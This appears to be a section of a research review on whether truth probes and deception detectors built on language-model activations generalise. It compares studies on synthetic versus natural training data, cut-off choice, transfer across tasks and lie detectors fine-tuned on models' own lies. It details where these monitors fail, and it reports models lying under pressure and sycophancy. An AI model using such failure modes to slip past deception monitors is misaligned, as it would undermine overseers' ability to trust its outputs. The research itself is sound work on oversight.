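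Azaria and Mitchell suggest that the probe may classify any plausible sentence as true. This fits the training data, where most false sentences were made by random substitution and many were odd. A cut-off of 0.5 separated those well enough from ordinary facts. But OPT's errors were made of the words to which it gave the highest probability, so the probe may have scored them much more like true statements. If true and false sentences both score high but the true ones still tend to score higher, raising the cut-off will improve accuracy without changing the probe's direction.

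The improvement requires labeled examples of the new text, because choosing the cut-off used about 74 of OPT's sentences. That left only about 171 sentences for the test, so the 71% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

The best layer also changed, from layer 20 for the six topics to layer 28 for OPT's own sentences, and Azaria and Mitchell had no explanation for this. A researcher who chose a layer using only the original dataset would have got 60% accuracy on OPT's sentences at the usual cut-off.

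### More plausible falsehoods

If odd falsehoods make the original test too easy, replacing them with plausible ones should lower the scores. Servedio and colleagues did this for the five table-based topics, using the reader model's perplexity to choose the false statements. They left out ChatGPT's facts because those didn't come from tables. They kept a fact only if its true version was among the 10% of candidates to which the reader model assigned the highest probability, since a model can't be expected to detect an error in a fact it hasn't learned.

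With Llama-2-7b at layer 16, probes trained on the original data averaged 83% on the original versions of the five topics and 74% on the new versions. The drop was uneven. Accuracy on cities fell only from 92% to 89%, but accuracy on animals fell from 78% to 58%. The new animal set has just 116 sentences, so its score is imprecise, but a drop of nearly 20 points is too large to be mostly noise. One of the probe's mistakes was to give "Tellurium has the atomic number of 82" a score of 0.998. (Tellurium's number is 52, and 82 is lead's.)

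Training on the more plausible falsehoods raised the average only from 74% to 77%, and made almost no difference with OPT at layer 20. This suggests that better negative examples are not enough to fix a probe, at least when the sentences still come from templates.

The remaining 74% is still meaningful because the reader model often assigned higher probability to the false statements in the new data than to the true ones, so a probe that only followed likelihood should have done badly. Servedio and colleagues take the result as support for Azaria and Mitchell's claim that the activations contain information about truth.

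### Sentences from the reader model

Servedio and colleagues' other test was much harder for the probes. They gave Llama-2-7b and OPT-6.7b trivia questions and sampled ten full-sentence answers to each. They kept the questions that the model answered correctly about half the time. GPT-4o mini labelled each answer by comparing it with the known correct one, so it did not have to rely on its own memory.

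Servedio and colleagues used questions from 14 quiz websites. They trained probes on answers to questions from 13 of the sites and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this for each site. Probes on the best layer averaged 59% for Llama and 58% for OPT, and adjusting the cut-off didn't help. When they trained on Azaria and Mitchell's dataset instead, most scores were still between 50% and 65%.

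Probes trained on the reader model's own answers also did little better than chance, even with nearly 5,000 answers from Llama alone. These scores therefore do not seem to result simply from a mismatch between artificial training statements and a model's natural output. Results were no better on TruthfulQA, where probes trained on half of each model's answers scored 48% to 54% on the other half.

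The choice of questions may explain much of this. Servedio and colleagues argue that a mixture of right and wrong answers shows that the model has some knowledge of the fact but tends to hallucinate. It could equally mean that the model encodes no definite answer, in which case its activations may contain little for a probe to detect. The test leaves out questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, so the 59% does not estimate how well a probe would do on a chatbot's ordinary output.

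Some individual scores suggest that wording is part of the problem. One probe gave "Roquefort cheese is made from sheep's milk" a score of 0.794 and the false version with cow's milk a higher score, 0.851. Another sentence stating the same fact about sheep's milk scored 0.488, just below the cut-off, so the probe classified it as false even though it had classified the first sentence as true.

### Training on one dataset or on forty

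Probes trained on human-written text can also transfer poorly. Liu and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA, whose answers people wrote, and tested them on eight other datasets. A logistic regression on LLaMA-2-7b-chat's activations scored 82% on held-out TruthfulQA questions but averaged only 54% on the other datasets, and a difference-of-means probe fell from 77% to 51%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63% on both TruthfulQA and the other datasets. Fine-tuning the whole model on TruthfulQA gave only 57% on the other datasets, so the poor transfer wasn't just due to the simplicity of linear probes.

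Liu and colleagues then trained on 41 datasets from many tasks, several with false answers written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Accuracy on tasks absent from training rose to about 70%, 14 points higher than that of the probe trained on a single dataset. The variety of datasets mattered much more than the number of examples. They used up to 800 examples from each dataset, but an average of 10 per dataset, or about 410 in total, was enough for high performance.

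The researchers needed more labelled data than that total. Their probe combines the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. To choose the heads, they trained a small probe on each of the model's 1,024 heads and compared the results on 100 further examples from each dataset. Unless they also used fewer examples for this step, it required about 4,100 labelled examples in addition to the 410.

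It's also unclear how much of the 70% comes from detecting truth and how much from detecting GPT-4's style. The test tasks included short-answer questions, and GPT-4 wrote false answers for at least one dataset of that kind, TriviaQA. A probe could therefore have learned GPT-4's style from the training tasks and used it in the test. Repeating the test with false answers written by people or by an unrelated model would help settle this.

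### How many generated examples a probe needs

Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, studied in much more detail how much generated data a probe needs, although not for truth. The probes detect whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, or whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Checkervarty trained them on between 10 and 590 conversations written by four language models and tested them on 14 sets of conversations, drawn mostly from existing datasets. The main model whose activations the probes read was Gemma-3-27B-IT.

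Checkervarty's main measure is the half-gain size, the number of examples at which a probe has made half of its eventual improvement.

| | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median half-gain size | 22 | 22 | 164 |
| AUROC lost by using 80 examples instead of 590 | 0.01–0.02 | 0.01–0.06 | 0.08–0.21 |
| AUROC on other kinds of generated conversation | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

The last row explains most of the difference. Each property covers several kinds of conversation. For example, a reply can fail to follow an instruction by refusing a harmless request or by repeating an answer that a new document has made outdated. Probes reached the half-gain point with only about 7 to 11 generated examples per kind, whichever property they were meant to detect. But a probe that had learned one kind of instruction failure was much worse at recognising the others, so the training data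 needed enough examples of each.

Checkervarty gives a rule of thumb for how many mixed examples it takes to replace one example of the right kind:

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

Here K is the number of kinds, and T is the AUROC when a probe trained on one kind is tested on the others. If transfer is perfect, T and R are both 1, so any example is as good as any other. If transfer is at chance, T is 0.5 and R equals K, so only examples of the right kind help. For the instruction probes, K is 6 and T is 0.80, which gives an R of 3, but the measured value was about 5. With generated data, the rule was within a factor of two on 8 of the 13 test sets it was checked on, so it is better for rough planning than for precise prediction.

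A researcher could apply the same method to truth by generating plain facts, negated facts and comparisons, then measuring transfer between them. They would need to use the formula carefully, because truth probes can transfer worse than chance. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on plain sentences ranked false negated sentences above true ones almost every time. That puts T near 0, outside the range the formula was designed for, and training on more plain sentences would make the probe more consistently wrong on negated ones.

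The choice of writer model also affected probe performance for some properties. With 590 examples and a prompt that described the test conversations, the high-stakes probes averaged between 0.93 and 0.95 whichever model wrote the data. The instruction probes ranged from 0.71 with Nemotron-3-Ultra to 0.93 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and both were still improving. A researcher who tries only one writer model may therefore mistake that model's weaknesses for weaknesses of the method.

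Like Liu and colleagues, Checkervarty used data beyond the training examples. Checkervarty used a separate set of real conversations, with 290 to 1,908 examples depending on the property, to decide when to stop training each probe. Someone who had only generated data might get worse results.

### Why the fact set hardly matters to a deception probe

The choice of statements seems to affect deception probes' scores much less than the choice of instructions. In Natarajan and colleagues' analysis of 2,000 such probes on Gemma-2-9B-IT, the instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in scores, the layer for 2.7%, the fact set for 2.5%, and the choice of tokens for 0.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0% and the fact set for 4.5%.

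These figures are a poor guide to truth probes. The examples used to train a deception probe are labeled by instruction, and each fact appears under both instructions, so replacing a fact about whales with one about volcanoes changes both classes in the same way. Replacing the statements in a truth probe's data can change what separates the classes.

The percentages also depend on which options the researchers tried. Suppose two instruction pairs give AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.60 with one fact set, and 0.88 and 0.58 with another. The instruction pair then accounts for more than 99% of the variation. If the second fact set gave 0.70 and 0.40, the instruction pair's share would fall to 69%, even though switching pairs would still change the AUROC by 0.30. The synthetic fact sets that Natarajan and colleagues added may also have been too alike to reveal much about the effect of changing the fact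 set.

Changing the training data more broadly made a large difference even to these probes. With the standard instruction pair, the average AUROC on ten deception datasets was 0.689. When Natarajan and colleagues instead trained a probe on part of each test dataset, it scored at least 0.993 on the rest of that dataset for nine of the ten. Some of the improvement may come from cues peculiar to each dataset, but the improvement still shows that the result for fact sets holds only within one design, where every reply is a short factual statement.

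Predictably, probes with that design can flag text that isn't deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues cite an earlier test in which lie detectors based on Zou and colleagues' method caught most lies but also responded to much besides lying. The detectors seemed to distinguish recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction. Natarajan and colleagues' own standard probe had the same problem and flagged a lot of harmless fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer about faults in the 737 MAX, which the model gave while playing a Boeing spokesperson.

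These false alarms are unsurprising if all the training replies are factual statements, because nothing in such data penalises a probe for responding to invention or role-play in general. A truth probe trained only on isolated facts could have the same problem, and a high score on other isolated facts wouldn't reveal it.

### Lies from the models themselves

One possible remedy is to replace the artificial statements with lies that models tell under pressure. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published by Anthropic. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families, in situations that gave the models a reason to lie, then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to judge whether a reply was a lie. These detectors are whole language models that output a verdict, not probes on activations, so the study is only indirect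 evidence about probes.

Training raised the detectors' AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data. On other types it reached only about 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting the same model without training. Detectors trained on one form of claimed inability worked on another, such as deliberately poor chess, but those trained on factual lies didn't work on role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors learned the surface form of each situation, even though they were trained on the models' own lies.

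Adding more types of lie to the training data didn't improve transfer either, which appears to contradict Liu and colleagues. Hopkins and colleagues may have seen no gain because they trained on at most half of their lie types, far fewer than 41 datasets, and because some of the types may have little in common. Their uncertain labels may also have contributed. About 25% changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with fuller information, and 46% did for one kind of sycophancy. Combining datasets won't help much if their labels describe different things, so variety is probably most useful to truth probes when every dataset applies the same standard of truth.

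### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

None of these studies shows whether model-written statements are better or worse training data than statements written by people or built from tables, because each comparison changes something else too. In Azaria and Mitchell's results, the topic changes along with the writer. CommonClaim differs from the templated statements in its labels and ambiguity as well as its writer, and Liu and colleagues' two training sets also differ in how many tasks they cover.

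A fair comparison would start from one list of facts and falsehoods, checked against reliable sources. A program would put each item into a template, a language model would write it as a sentence, and a person would do the same without seeing the model's version. Someone would check that the rewriting hadn't changed any labels. The researchers would then train the same kind of probe on each version, using the same reader model, layer and number of statements. They would test all the probes on text from sources unlike any of the three training sets, and choose any cut-offs the same way.

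This would measure only the effect of wording, but the writer also decides which falsehoods to include. Falsehoods made from a table tend to be random mismatches, while a person or a model can choose common misconceptions. A second experiment would let each method produce its own falsehoods, with the true facts still fixed. If model-written data did better in the second experiment but not in the first, its advantage would come from the choice of falsehoods, and filling a program's templates with the model's falsehoods could give the same advantage.

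Both experiments would need several writer models and several human writers, because one unusually good or bad writer could decide the result. They would also need repeated training runs on different samples. Even with eight runs at each size, Checkervarty's measured gains from adding data had a standard error of 0.005 to 0.01 AUROC, so a single run per method could easily rank the methods incorrectly.

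Nobody appears to have run this comparison for truth probes. Checkervarty came closest, training probes for other properties on generated and real conversations of the same kinds. Probes trained on real conversations reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, whereas those trained on generated ones levelled off at 0.84 to 0.96, and adding more generated conversations didn't close the gap. But the real training conversations came from the same sources as the test conversations, which gave them an advantage unrelated to who wrote them. Part of the gap also came from the instructions given to the writer model. When a model first studied real examples from a test source and then wrote the generation prompts, the AUROC on that source rose by as much as 0.23.
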